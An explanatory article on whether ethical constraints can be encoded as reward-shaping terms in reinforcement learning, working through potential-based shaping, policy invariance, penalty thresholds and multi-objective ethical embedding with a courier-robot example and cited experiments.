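# Encoding ethical constraints as reward-shaping terms in reinforcement learning

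## What are a reward, a shaping term and an ethical constraint?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most numerical reward. The designer writes the rule that assigns the reward, rather than telling the agent what to do in each situation. Considerations the rule leaves out don't affect what the agent learns. For example, a delivery robot rewarded only for speed will cut across a flower bed whenever that is quicker.

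One remedy is to add the missing consideration to the reward. The designer can subtract points when the robot tramples flowers, or add some when it goes around them. Researchers have tried this many times, partly because it doesn't require changing the learning algorithm. It is not obvious whether a number added to a reward can serve as a moral limit, and stating the question precisely takes a little mathematics.

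### The decision problem

The usual setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice. Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, define it as a tuple of five things, ⟨S, A, R, T, γ⟩:

- S is the set of states the world can be in, and A the set of actions.
- R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s.
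- T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.
- γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities T gives for the next state depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. This assumption causes trouble when a norm concerns earlier events, as norms about promises do. A policy, written π, assigns each state either an action or a probability for each action.

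A run through the MDP produces a sequence of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on. The return is their discounted sum:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The first reward counts in full, the next is multiplied by the discount factor γ, and the one after by γ². According to *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025), an overview of the field, discounting keeps the return finite when a run could go on forever and favours policies that reach their goal sooner. With γ = 0, the agent would maximise only the immediate reward. One can also read 1 − γ as the probability that the run ends at the next step, which is a reason to give earlier rewards more weight.

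Since chance may enter into both the transitions and the policy, what matters is the expected return. The value function V^π(s) is the return an agent can expect if it starts in state s and follows π. The Q-function is a small variation on it. Q^π(s, a) is the expected return of taking action a in state s, whatever π would have recommended there, and following π afterwards:

Q^π(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V^π(s′), with the sum running over all next states s′.

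An optimal policy has the highest expected return from every state. Its value function and Q-function are written V∗ and Q∗, and the best action in state s is the a with the largest Q∗(s, a). In the set-up Abel and colleagues describe, a learning agent knows the states, the actions, γ and sometimes the reward function, and has to discover the rest, including Q∗, by acting. In the simplest method, Q-learning, the agent keeps a table of estimated Q-values and corrects an entry each time it sees what an action led to. When there are too many states for a table, a neural network supplies the estimates.

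### A courier and a garden

A courier robot has to bring a parcel to a door. It earns 10 on the move that reaches the door and nothing on any other move, and its discount factor is 0.9. It can take two routes from its starting corner. The shortcut takes two moves, one into a private garden and one from there to the door. The garden's owner has asked people to stay out. The way round follows the street and takes four moves. Every move succeeds, and the run ends at the door.

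| Route | Rewards, move by move | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Through the garden | 0, 10 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| Round by the street | 0, 0, 0, 10 | 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29 |

At the starting corner, then, Q∗ is 9 for entering the garden and 7.29 for taking the street. Left alone, the robot trespasses.

The robot crosses the garden only because the other route takes two more moves, and discounting lowers its return. With γ = 1 both routes would return 10 and the robot would be indifferent between them. The owner's request appears nowhere in the tuple, so it changes no transition probability and no reward. Longer training would therefore not help, because even a robot with a perfect model of the town would still cross the garden.

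### Adding to the reward

A shaping term is any extra reward F that the designer adds to the task reward R, the reward for the job itself:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + F(s, a, s′)

Here the rewards may also depend on the next state s′. This is a convenience and changes little, since averaging over the possible next states always gives a reward of the form R(s, a).

Designers first used shaping terms to speed up learning. The courier earns nothing until it reaches the door, and in a large town an agent that starts by moving at random may take a very long time to get there. A small extra reward for each move that brings it closer to the door helps guide it. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, describe shaping this way, as additional training rewards that guide the learner. Laud and DeJong (2002), in *Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, applied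 it to a simulated two-legged walker, adding positive or negative increments to the task reward that emerged from the walker's first experiences instead of being fixed beforehand. Shaping has since come to cover many more techniques, and *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes novelty bonuses that fade with time and reward programs that large AI models write and revise.

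In all of these cases the designer wants the agent to learn the same task faster. But the extra reward may distort the task, so that the agent learns a policy that is best under R′ and poor under R. Ng and colleagues proved that one form of shaping, called potential-based shaping, never does this.

An ethical term is a shaping term that the designer adds to change the optimal policy for the task, because that policy is morally unacceptable. We can write it as F = wE, where E scores a move morally (say, −1 for the move into the garden and 0 for every other move) and w, the ethical weight, sets how much that score counts against the delivery. The formula for R′ is the same as for a guiding term, but a guiding term works if the courier learns to cross the garden after fewer attempts, while an ethical term works if the courier stops crossing it. A proof that F leaves the optimal policy unchanged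 is therefore welcome to a designer who only wants faster learning, but such a term seems, at least at first, useless for keeping the courier out of the garden.

### What a norm can ask for

So far the norm has been a prohibition, which rules out an act. A norm can also be an obligation, which requires an act. For example, if the robot breaks a flowerpot, it must tell the owner. Norms can also recommend what philosophers call supererogatory acts, which are good but not required, such as carrying a neighbour's post along on the way.

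*Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) distinguishes deontic words ("required", "forbidden", "permissible", "optional") from evaluative words ("good", "bad", "better", "worse"). Evaluative words come in degrees, since one act can be slightly or much better than another, but no act is slightly forbidden. Because a reward is a number and also comes in degrees, the paper concludes that a reward signal cannot by itself express any deontic category. It ties right and wrong to the optimal policy instead, so that an act is right, relative to a given reward function, if it is part of an optimal policy.

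Attaching −1 to the courier's move into the garden makes the move worse but does not by itself forbid it. Whether the move is wrong, in the sense that no optimal policy contains it, depends on the rest of the MDP, including how long the street is and how much the parcel is worth. Knoks and Slavkovik would prefer a separate reward function for morality in any case. They argue that a sum of task points and moral penalties represents neither morality nor self-interest, and that there is no principled basis for calling the resulting policy moral.

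Optional good acts are the hardest to encode as rewards. Suppose that the designer offers a bonus for carrying the neighbour's post. If the bonus exceeds the reward lost by taking the detour, every optimal policy includes the detour, and leaving the post behind is a mistake in the same way as neglecting a duty. If the bonus is smaller than the lost reward, no optimal policy includes the detour. The act is optional only if the two are exactly equal, which a designer can hardly count on.

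Penalizing a wrong action and rewarding its alternative can also produce the same behavior. If the robot is at a corner with only two exits, a penalty of b for entering the garden shifts the comparison between the routes by the same amount as a bonus of b for taking the street. The two have different effects if the robot can also hand the parcel back undelivered, because the bonus makes the street more attractive relative to giving up, while the penalty leaves that comparison unchanged.

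A further distinction applies to all these forms. Knoks and Slavkovik note that a moral standard may apply to the actions an agent can perform or to the states of affairs it can bring about. In the garden example, a norm about outcomes might require that the lawn stay whole, in which case tracks count as damage whoever leaves them. A norm about the robot's own acts might require only that the robot keep out. While the robot is the only thing moving, both norms require it to stay off the lawn. But suppose that two other couriers are about to cross the lawn, and the robot can stop them only by rolling in and shutting the far gate. The norm about outcomes now favours going in, since one set of tracks is better than two, while the norm about the robot's own acts still requires it to stay out. The norms also differ if a passing van shoves the robot over the fence, because the lawn is damaged but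 not through any act of the robot's.

In the reward, a norm about outcomes naturally becomes a term that depends on the next state s′ (the condition of the lawn), and a norm about acts becomes a term that depends on the action a. After averaging over next states, both are numbers attached to state-action pairs, and nobody could tell from the numbers which norm the designer had in mind. It is also unclear whether either version captures the point of the owner's request, which may have more to do with respect for the owner than with the condition of the lawn.

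### From rules to rewards

The idea of teaching ethics through rewards came out of machine ethics, which studies how to make autonomous systems behave ethically. The field has grown quickly since a workshop in 2006. Its researchers long preferred logic, and Abel and colleagues survey several systems that use it. Briggs and Scheutz built a robot architecture that rejects an instruction if it fails any of a set of conditions, one of which is that obeying must not violate a normative principle. MedEthEx, a program for medical dilemmas, learned from examples how to rank a list of duties that its makers had supplied. Abel and colleagues object that somebody has to write the rules or duties for these systems in advance, and that the systems cannot combine learning about ethics with acting while uncertain about it.

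Their own proposal is to treat the correct ethical utility function as a hidden fact about the world that the agent has to find out. They model this as a partially observable MDP, in which the agent receives observations instead of seeing the state directly. One of their two test cases, Cake or Death, comes from Stuart Armstrong. The agent believes that either baking cakes for people or killing them is ethical, with equal probability. It can bake a cake for one person (worth 1 if baking is ethical), kill three people (worth 3 if killing is ethical) or first ask a companion which is ethical, without losing any utility. The expected utility is 0.5 for baking straight away, 1.5 for killing straight away and 2 for asking first and acting on the answer, so the agent asks.

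In the other case, Burning Room, a robot must fetch an object from a room that may be on fire, without knowing whether its owner cares more about the object or the robot. A short route through the fire will probably destroy the robot, a long route avoids the flames, and asking the owner lowers the robot's reward by 0.5. Abel and colleagues conclude that the robot should ask whenever there is a fire, but their printed values do not fully support this. If the robot initially considers both preferences equally likely, asking is worth at most 5.6 and the long route 5.7, so the conclusion holds only if the robot already thinks the owner is more likely to prefer the object. The error matters little to their general argument, but it shows that a supposedly ethical choice can depend on a difference of 0.1 in expected reward.

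Knoks and Slavkovik have a more basic objection to Cake or Death. They argue that the model implies killing three people is the morally best thing to do in one of its states, and that the agent's policy is "sensible" only in that it maximises expected reward. They also observe that this agent has no goal except to act morally. The courier does have another goal, as do most machines that people would buy. An ethical term is meant for agents like these, and it adds a moral part to the existing task reward. *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) is an early proposal of this kind. It lets designers concentrate on the task and takes the ethical part from human behaviour, assuming that most of what people do is ethical whatever their goal.

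*Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024), a systematic review, searched seven databases for work published before 4 January 2024 and got 605 hits. Most were irrelevant, and the review gives the number of relevant papers as 62 in one place and 48 in another. To get ethical behaviour, researchers altered the reward function more often than the policy. The review lists 22 papers under the reward function and 8 under the policy, with a few under both. Output rose steadily from 2020 and was highest in 2023, the last year the search covered.

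The review found that most of these papers do not state which ethical theory they follow. Research teams seldom share test environments, and they usually compare an ethical agent with one that has no ethics rather than with a rival design. Many of the examples are grids with forbidden squares, and Vishwanath and colleagues found it hard to see what made them ethical problems rather than matters of safety or preference. When the courier example is written as an MDP, the garden is just another forbidden square. The owner's request makes the example a moral one, and the designer has to encode that request in F by hand.

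## Can a shaping term that preserves the optimal policy make an agent ethical?

A hand-written F can easily spoil the task. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles around its starting point. Potential-based shaping, the form that Ng and colleagues proved safe, cannot cause this. An ethical term of this form could not ruin the delivery, but it could not make trespassing a mistake either. It can still affect what the robot does while it is learning.

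### Why the extra rewards cancel

The construction starts from a potential Φ, a function that assigns a number to each state. One can picture it as the height of the ground. The shaping term for a move from s to s′ is the discounted potential of the new state minus the potential of the old one:

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng and colleagues proved that a policy is then optimal for R + F exactly when it is optimal for R alone. This property, policy invariance, holds for every Φ and all transition probabilities, given some conditions on how runs end.

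The proof consists of adding up F along a run. If the run passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_N, the discounted shaping rewards are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels against the −γΦ(s₁) that comes out of the second, and the same happens at every later state. Only the two ends of the run remain. With G for the return from the task reward and G′ for the return with shaping,

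G′ = G + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The agent cannot influence Φ(s₀), since it has not yet acted. If the other leftover term, γᴺΦ(s_N), is zero, shaping changes the return of every run from s₀ by the same amount, and so changes the expected return of every policy by that amount. The ranking of the policies and the gaps in expected return between them therefore stay the same.

The same result holds for Q∗. It satisfies the Bellman equation, by which the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action after it:

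Q∗(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) [R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q∗(s′, a′)]

Here the sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over next actions a′. Now subtract Φ(s) from both sides, and inside the bracket add γΦ(s′) and take it away again:

Q∗(s, a) − Φ(s) = Σ T(s, a, s′) [R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q∗(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

This is the Bellman equation for the shaped reward, with Q∗ − Φ in place of Q∗. So the optimal Q-values under shaping are Q∗(s, a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) does not depend on a, shaping subtracts the same amount from the value of every action in a state, and the best action does not change.

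### Where the run ends

The proof works only if the leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N) disappears. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) show in *Calculus on MDPs* that this happens in an endless run when the discount factor is below 1 and the potential is bounded, because γᴺ then shrinks the term to zero as N grows. For the case without discounting, Ng and colleagues assume that every policy eventually reaches a final state that gives no further rewards.

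Runs that end need more care because the agent's actions help determine where they end. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. Entering the first earns nothing and entering the second earns 100, so the agent should choose the second. Suppose the first has a potential of 1,000, the second has a potential of 10, and the state before them has a potential of zero. With shaping, entering the first earns 1,000γ and entering the second earns 100 + 10γ, so the agent wrongly chooses the first for any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1.

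Grześ's solution is to set the potential to zero in whatever state the run stops, including when the trainer cuts the run off after a fixed number of steps. His earlier suggestion of setting the last shaping reward to zero does not help, because potentials one step before the end can cause the same distortion.

### The refunded penalty

The courier can be given an ethical term of this form, with Φ equal to −5 in the garden and 0 everywhere else, including at the door.

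| Route | Task rewards | Shaping rewards | Return with shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the garden | 0, 10 | −4.5, +5 | −4.5 + 0.9 × 15 = 9 |
| Round by the street | 0, 0, 0, 10 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29 |

The robot receives a penalty of 4.5 on entering the garden and a reward of 5 on leaving it. The reward comes one move later, so its discounted value at the starting corner is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, which cancels the penalty. Each route therefore has the same return as it did without the shaping term, and the robot still trespasses.

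Raising the penalty changes nothing. With a potential of −5,000, the robot would lose 4,500 at the gate and gain 5,000 on the next move, which is worth 4,500 after discounting. It also doesn't matter when the robot leaves. With the original potential of −5, each move spent waiting in the garden earns 0.9 × (−5) + 5 = 0.5. If the robot waits there forever, these rewards add up to 0.5 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5, which cancels the penalty for entering.

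If the designer also gives the door a potential of −5 to withhold the refund, the robot still goes through the garden. This change breaks Grześ's condition, so the returns shift unequally, to 4.95 through the garden and 4.01 by the street. Arriving by either route is now worth 10 + 0.9Φ(door), and the shorter route is better as long as this sum is positive. The street is better only if Φ(door) is below about −11.1. Delivering the parcel then brings a net loss, and the robot takes the street because it delays that loss. If the robot were allowed to wait at the corner, it would never deliver the parcel.

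The designer could also distinguish two final states, "delivered after trespassing" and "delivered without trespassing", and give only the first a negative potential. This can work, but only because the term is no longer policy-invariant. It becomes an ordinary penalty that the robot receives at the end of the run, and the state has to record where the robot has been.

### Terms of any other form

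So far this is only half of the theorem, the half by which potential-based terms are sufficient for policy invariance. Ng and colleagues also proved that the form is necessary, in the sense that any other transformation may lead to suboptimal policies "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP". (They set aside multiplying the whole reward by a positive number, which never changes the optimal policy.)

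The proof shows only that for any F not of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), there is some MDP in which adding F changes the set of optimal policies. F may leave that set unchanged in other MDPs, including the one the designer is using.

A result from Jenner and colleagues shows that the plain penalty of −1 for moving into the garden is not potential-based. They call a reward function conservative, a term borrowed from physics, if any two endless runs from the same state collect the same total from it, and they prove that the conservative functions are exactly the ones that come from a bounded potential. The penalty is not conservative, since the garden route collects −1 from it and the street collects 0. Yet it doesn't change the optimal policy in the courier's town, because the garden returns −1 + 9 = 8 and the street returns 7.29. If the street took three moves instead of four, it would return 8.1,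 and the same penalty would keep the robot out of the garden.

The original proof allows for worlds in which any action might lead to any state, but a designer often knows that some moves are impossible. A robot cannot jump across town, for instance. Jenner and colleagues extended the result to designers who know only which moves are impossible. Potential-based terms are still the only ones that preserve the optimal policies in every world consistent with that knowledge and for every task reward, provided that wherever a state has two possible successors, different actions could lead to them. A designer who fully knows a particular MDP may find other terms that preserve its optimal policies, as the penalty of −1 shows.

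### What follows for ethical terms

An ethical term meant to change the agent's final behavior therefore cannot be potential-based. It must also be large enough to change that behavior in the particular MDP.

In any task where the best policy commits a violation, that policy has a higher expected return than every policy that avoids the violation. However well Φ captures the moral facts, a potential-based term changes all these returns by the same amount, so the violating policy keeps the same advantage (1.71 in the courier's case).

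Such a term cannot even break ties between optimal policies, because policy invariance preserves the whole set of them. Without discounting (γ = 1), the courier's two routes both return 10, and the designer would surely prefer that the robot take the street. With Φ(garden) = −5, the shaping term subtracts 5 when the robot enters the garden and adds 5 on the next move, so both routes still return 10 and remain optimal. The same holds for potentials that change sign, or that reward the street instead of penalising the garden.

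Keeping the ranking of policies fixed is useful when a shaping term is meant only to guide learning. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) have a small vision language model compare pairs of images from a robot's task and pick the one closer to the goal, then turn its preferences into a potential. They argue that the model's mistakes only reduce the gain in learning speed, because the ranking of policies stays the same however wrong the potential is. If the model instead judged which image showed more respect for the neighbours, neither its errors nor its correct judgements would change that ranking, so the shaping term would do no lasting harm to the task but also bring the neighbours no lasting benefit.

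A potential-based term is useful in an ethical design only when something else, such as a large enough penalty that is not potential-based, already makes the ethical policy optimal. The term can then help the agent find that policy sooner without changing which policy is optimal.

### What the term changes during learning

The theorem concerns optimal policies, which an agent does not have while it is still learning. The owner of the garden presumably minds every crossing, including those during training. Learning speed also matters for the job itself, and Ng and colleagues report that potentials based on distances or subgoals substantially reduced learning time. In one of their tests, the agent crossed a grid on which a move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction. They estimated the number of moves remaining roughly, as the distance to the goal divided by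 0.8, and used the negative of that estimate as the potential.

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains what a potential does to a learner. Q-learning corrects its table after each move by

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where α, the learning rate, sets how far each correction goes. Wiewiora compares two learners. One starts with some table Q₀ and receives potential-based shaping rewards. The other receives no shaping rewards, but starts with Φ(s) already added to every entry for state s. At the first correction the bracket for the shaped learner is

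r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q₀(s′, a′) − Q₀(s, a)

and the bracket for the other learner contains the same terms in a different order. So both tables change by the same amount, and by induction they go on doing so for as long as the learners have the same experiences. The tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for all actions in a state. Most of the usual rules for choosing actions look only at differences between Q-values, so both learners also behave alike. In other words, a potential acts as an initial opinion about each state, and experience can correct it.

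In the courier example, suppose all the robot's estimates start at 0 and α is 1, so each new estimate replaces the old one. On its first run, the robot happens to go through the garden, which leaves an estimate of −4.5 for entering and 15 for leaving. On the next run, it takes the street because the estimate for the street is still 0, which is higher than −4.5. After four runs by the street, the value of the delivery has propagated back to the starting corner, and the estimate for taking the street is 7.29. From then on, a robot that always picks the action with the highest estimate keeps to the street.

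The robot behaves as the owner asked, but only because it has never updated its estimate for entering the garden to account for what comes after. If it enters once more, the estimate rises to −4.5 + 0.9 × 15 = 9, and from then on it crosses the garden every time. Most learners make occasional random moves to discover such errors. The potential can thus reduce violations early on and determine which policy an imperfect learner settles on, including which of two tied policies, but it protects the garden less as the robot learns better.

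A low potential can also slow learning. Wiewiora points out that if the initial estimates are below the true values, an agent may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to first find the goal. With optimistic estimates in a deterministic world, the time is only polynomial. If a designer put a strongly negative potential on half the town as a precaution, it might keep the agent from delivering parcels.

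The potential that makes the task easiest to learn may be bad for the garden. Ng and colleagues suggest a potential that approximates V∗, the optimal value function, because the shaped values are all zero when the potential equals V∗. For the courier, V∗ is 9 at the starting corner, 10 in the garden and 8.1 at the first stop on the street. Using V∗ as the potential gives a shaping reward of 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 for entering the garden and 0.9 × 8.1 − 9 = −1.71 for taking the street, so the robot would learn to trespass sooner.

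Even using V∗ as the potential doesn't guarantee fast learning. In an earlier paper, *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Müller and Kudenko tested it on a 25-by-25 grid and found that the benefit depended on the initial Q-values. Under this potential, optimal actions have a shaped value of 0 and all others have a lower value, so if the Q-table starts at 0, an untried action has the same estimated value as an optimal one.

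Wiewiora's equivalence is exact only for learners with the same sequence of experiences, and *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) describes its conditions as unrealistically strict. Neural networks do not keep a separate entry for every state and action, so experiments are needed to show how a potential affects them.

### An experiment with lava

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, ran such an experiment with PPO, a widely used algorithm that trains a neural network to choose actions. The agent had to cross a 9 × 9 grid to reach a goal. A wall blocked the way in one task and a line of lava in the other, each with a single opening. Stepping into the lava ended the run with no reward. The agent saw only a 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 patch of nearby squares. Khabibullaev and Dandekar note that the guarantee still holds for such an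 agent because the shaping rewards cancel along every run, whatever the agent can see.

They compared two potentials, one based on the straight-line distance to the goal and the other on the length of the shortest walkable path. Both were −1 at the start and rose towards 0 at the goal. Each condition had ten runs of three million steps, for 160 runs in all.

Both potentials leave the optimal policy unchanged, but the agents learned very differently. On the lava task, the shortest-path potential clearly sped up learning, while the straight-line potential gave no detectable benefit over no shaping. On the wall task with the smaller view, 3 of the 10 runs with the shortest-path potential never learned to reach the goal, whereas all 10 runs without shaping did. Müller and Kudenko's claim that a poor potential only slows learning is correct about the optimum, but the agents in the failed runs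 were walking in loops after three million training steps. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested one possible explanation for the failures, that a negative potential gives the agent a small reward for every step it spends away from the goal. They reversed that effect by adding a constant to the potential, but 2 of 10 runs still failed. They leave the cause open.

The deaths in lava are more directly relevant to ethics. The table shows the share of training runs that ended in lava during the first 500,000 steps.

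| Potential | 7 × 7 view | 5 × 5 view |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5% | 18.7% |
| Shortest path | 28.9% | 43.0% |
| Straight line | 53.3% | 58.2% |
| Straight line, lowered next to lava | 56.3% | not tested |

Shaping increased the deaths, as Khabibullaev and Dandekar had predicted from the condition on final states. Lava ends the run, so its potential must be zero. An agent that steps into it from a square with a potential of −0.5 immediately receives a shaping reward of 0.5, while the best safe step from that square gives about 0.12 with the straight-line potential. The shaping rewards over a whole run have the same total whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so the optimal policy still avoids the lava. But until an agent finds the goal, it has only the shaping rewards to guide it.

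The last row of the table is the most similar to the courier's ethical term. In that test, the designers lowered the potential by about 0.12 on squares next to the lava to make the agent keep its distance. This change did not detectably affect how fast the agents learned, and it did not reduce deaths. An agent that steps from such a square into the lava immediately gets the 0.12 back. The only opening is also in the same row as the lava, so the lowered potential discourages the agent from going through it.

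The ethical term has an advantage in the garden that it lacks with the lava, because the robot's run continues after it trespasses. The designer can give the garden itself a negative potential, which penalises the forbidden move and delays the offsetting reward until later. When the violation ends the run, the offsetting reward comes with the violation. Adding a constant to all the other potentials would make the fatal step less rewarding, but it would reduce the reward for the final step to the goal by the same amount. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tried this only on the task without lava.

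Their evidence is limited to two small tasks and one configuration of PPO, and they call the comparison of deaths exploratory. Their software also rescaled the rewards during training, so Wiewiora's equivalence held only approximately. Still, a designer who wants fewer violations during training would have to count them, because a proof of policy invariance does not imply a reduction.

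## How large must an ethical reward term be to change what the agent does?

The courier robot's return is 9 through the garden and 7.29 by the street, a difference of 1.71. A penalty of w on the move into the garden lowers that route's return to 9 − w, so the robot changes its route only when w exceeds 1.71. At exactly 1.71, both routes are optimal. Any larger penalty produces the same optimal policy, whether it is 2 or 2,000.

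To change what the agent does, the penalty for trespassing must exceed the reward the agent would lose by taking the detour. This threshold doesn't depend on how wrong trespassing is or how much the owner minds, so a designer can't find a sufficient penalty by considering the norm alone.

### What moves the threshold

Suppose that the delivery company values the parcel at 100 instead of 10. The routes then return 90 and 72.9, and the threshold rises to 17.1. This rescaling is harmless for the delivery, and a programmer might do it for numerical reasons without thinking of the garden, but a penalty of 2 would no longer keep the robot out. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2021) treats this sensitivity to scale as a known weakness of adding ethical rewards to task rewards, and argues that it matters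 most when the agent has to comply fully. For example, a robot that buys things for people should never steal them, whatever the purchase is worth.

The threshold also depends on the discount factor, the map and the timing of the penalty. The gap between the routes is 10(γ − γ³), which is 0.20 when γ is 0.99 and 3.75 when γ is 0.5. With γ at 0.9, if roadworks add one move to the street route, that route returns 6.56 and the threshold becomes 2.44. If the robot sometimes starts from a cul-de-sac where the garden route still takes two moves but the street route takes eight, the penalty there must exceed 4.22. On the original map, a penalty applied when the robot leaves the garden instead of when it enters must exceed 1.9, because the robot discounts it by one more step.

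There is a crude way around all this. From any starting point two moves from the door, the garden route returns 9, and a robot that stays out can't do worse than 0. A penalty above 9 therefore works however long the street is. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) uses the same kind of reasoning for unsafe states in general. In its model an unsafe state traps the agent and yields −C on every later step. An agent that acts safely can stay safe forever, and so earns at least r_min/(1 − γ), where r_min is the lowest ordinary reward. An agent that acts unsafely gets at most the highest ordinary reward, r_max, for the H steps before the harm arrives, and −C after that. Comparing the two totals gives a sufficient penalty:

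C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

The designer needs to know only the range of the rewards, the discount factor and the longest delay between a bad action and its harm. A long delay can make the required ethical reward term large. With γ = 0.9 and harm after 20 steps, the first term is about eight times the range of rewards.

*ROSARL* (2023) has the agent estimate even these quantities itself. The agent tracks the highest and lowest rewards and values it has encountered, estimates a sufficient penalty from them, and uses that estimate as its reward whenever it reaches an unsafe state such as lava. The designer doesn't have to calculate the penalty, but the agent has to make some mistakes before the estimate is useful.

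### Keeping the ethical score separate

Rodriguez-Soto and his co-authors wanted the smallest sufficient weight for a given environment, and a proof that one exists. They call their method ethical embedding. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, in *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, a workshop paper from 2021, begin by keeping the two kinds of reward apart, in a vector:

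(R₀, R_N + R_E)

R₀ is the task reward. R_N, the normative part, penalises norm violations and is never positive. R_E, the evaluative part, rewards praiseworthy acts and is never negative. Every policy has values V₀, V_N and V_E for these three parts.

A policy is *ethical* if no other policy has a higher V_N and no other policy has a higher V_E. It is *ethical-optimal* if it also has the highest V₀ among the ethical policies. The designer's problem is to find a weight w such that every policy that is optimal for the single reward

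R₀ + w(R_N + R_E)

is ethical-optimal. An agent with an ordinary learning algorithm can then train on that one reward.

Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, derive the scores from a list of norms and a rating function. Each norm prohibits, permits or obliges an action. The function rates actions from −1 (strongly against the moral value) to 1 (strongly for it). Each violated norm contributes −1 to R_N, whether the norm is minor or grave. A praiseworthy act adds its rating to R_E, and a blameworthy but permitted act adds 0.

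To illustrate the evaluative part with the courier's neighbour, suppose the robot can carry the neighbour's post along the street. The way round then takes five moves. The robot hands over the post on the third move, and the designer gives +1 for doing so.

| Policy | Task value V₀ | Ethical value V_N + V_E |
|---|---|---|
| Through the garden | 9 | −1 |
| Round by the street | 7.29 | 0 |
| Round by the street with the post | 6.56 | 0.81 |

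Only the last policy is ethical by the definition. A robot that keeps off the lawn but leaves the post behind breaks no norm, yet it counts as unethical because another policy earns more praise. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues introduce the evaluative part to make room for acts that are good but not required, yet their definition requires those acts. They concede that the definition looks too restrictive and defend it as necessary for the guarantee. This defence gives a mathematical reason to adopt the definition, but little reason to believe that the robot is obliged to make the neighbour's delivery.

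### Finding the smallest sufficient weight

The first of the algorithm's three steps computes the convex hull, the set of policies that are optimal for at least one weight w. Each policy's total value is V₀ + w(V_N + V_E), a straight line in w whose slope is the policy's ethical value.

In the example, carrying the post beats the plain street route once w exceeds 0.9, and the garden beats it until w reaches 1.71. No weight therefore makes the plain street route the best of the three, so the algorithm discards it.

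The second step picks two value vectors from the hull, the one with the highest ethical value and the one with the second highest. Here they are (6.56, 0.81) and (9, −1). The third step solves for the weight at which the first overtakes the second:

6.56 + 0.81w > 9 − w, so w > 1.35 or so

Two vectors are enough because steeper lines become the highest as w grows, and the last change on the hull is always from the second-steepest line to the steepest. The first step is necessary for the same reason. A designer who skipped it would compare the post route with the plain street route, get a threshold of 0.9, and perhaps choose a weight of 1. The robot would then cross the garden, for a total of 8 against 7.37.

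When runs can start in several states, a single weight has to satisfy the inequality for every starting state. Computing the hull takes most of the time. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues adapt an existing algorithm, Convex Hull Value Iteration, which takes on the order of n log n times as long as solving an ordinary MDP, where n is the number of policies on the hull. They save time by considering only weights of the form (1, w).

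### The public civility game

The test case is a small grid where two agents walk to their destinations. Garbage blocks the left agent's way. The left agent can push the garbage aside, which may hit the right agent, or push it to a wastebasket, which takes longer. The right agent always walks forward, except on the first step, when it stands still half of the time.

The left agent earns 20 for reaching its destination and −1 for every other move. The designers add an evaluative reward of 10 for putting the garbage in a wastebasket and a normative penalty of −10 for throwing it at the other agent. With a discount factor of 0.7, the hull contains three policies.

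| Policy | Task value | Ethical value | Optimal for w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical: pushes the garbage aside regardless | 4.67 | −5 | 0 to 0.52 |
| Regimented: never hits the other agent | 1.43 | 1.2 | 0.52 to 0.7 |
| Ethical: always uses a wastebasket | 0.59 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

These values imply that the unethical policy reaches the destination in four moves and the ethical one in six. The regimented policy's values are consistent with it taking five moves in half of the runs, without using the wastebasket, and six in the other half. The reward of 10 for the wastebasket is discounted to 2.4 because it comes on the fifth move. The threshold depends on this discounting. For the same runs, a discount factor of 0.9 would lower it from 0.7 to about 0.36. The ethical policy would overtake the unethical one at that weight, and the regimented policy would not be the best at any weight.

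Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues set the weight to 0.71 and trained the agent with Q-learning for 5,000 iterations. It learned to take the garbage to the wastebasket, and within fewer than 1,500 episodes its values settled at 0.59 and 2.4, exactly as calculated.

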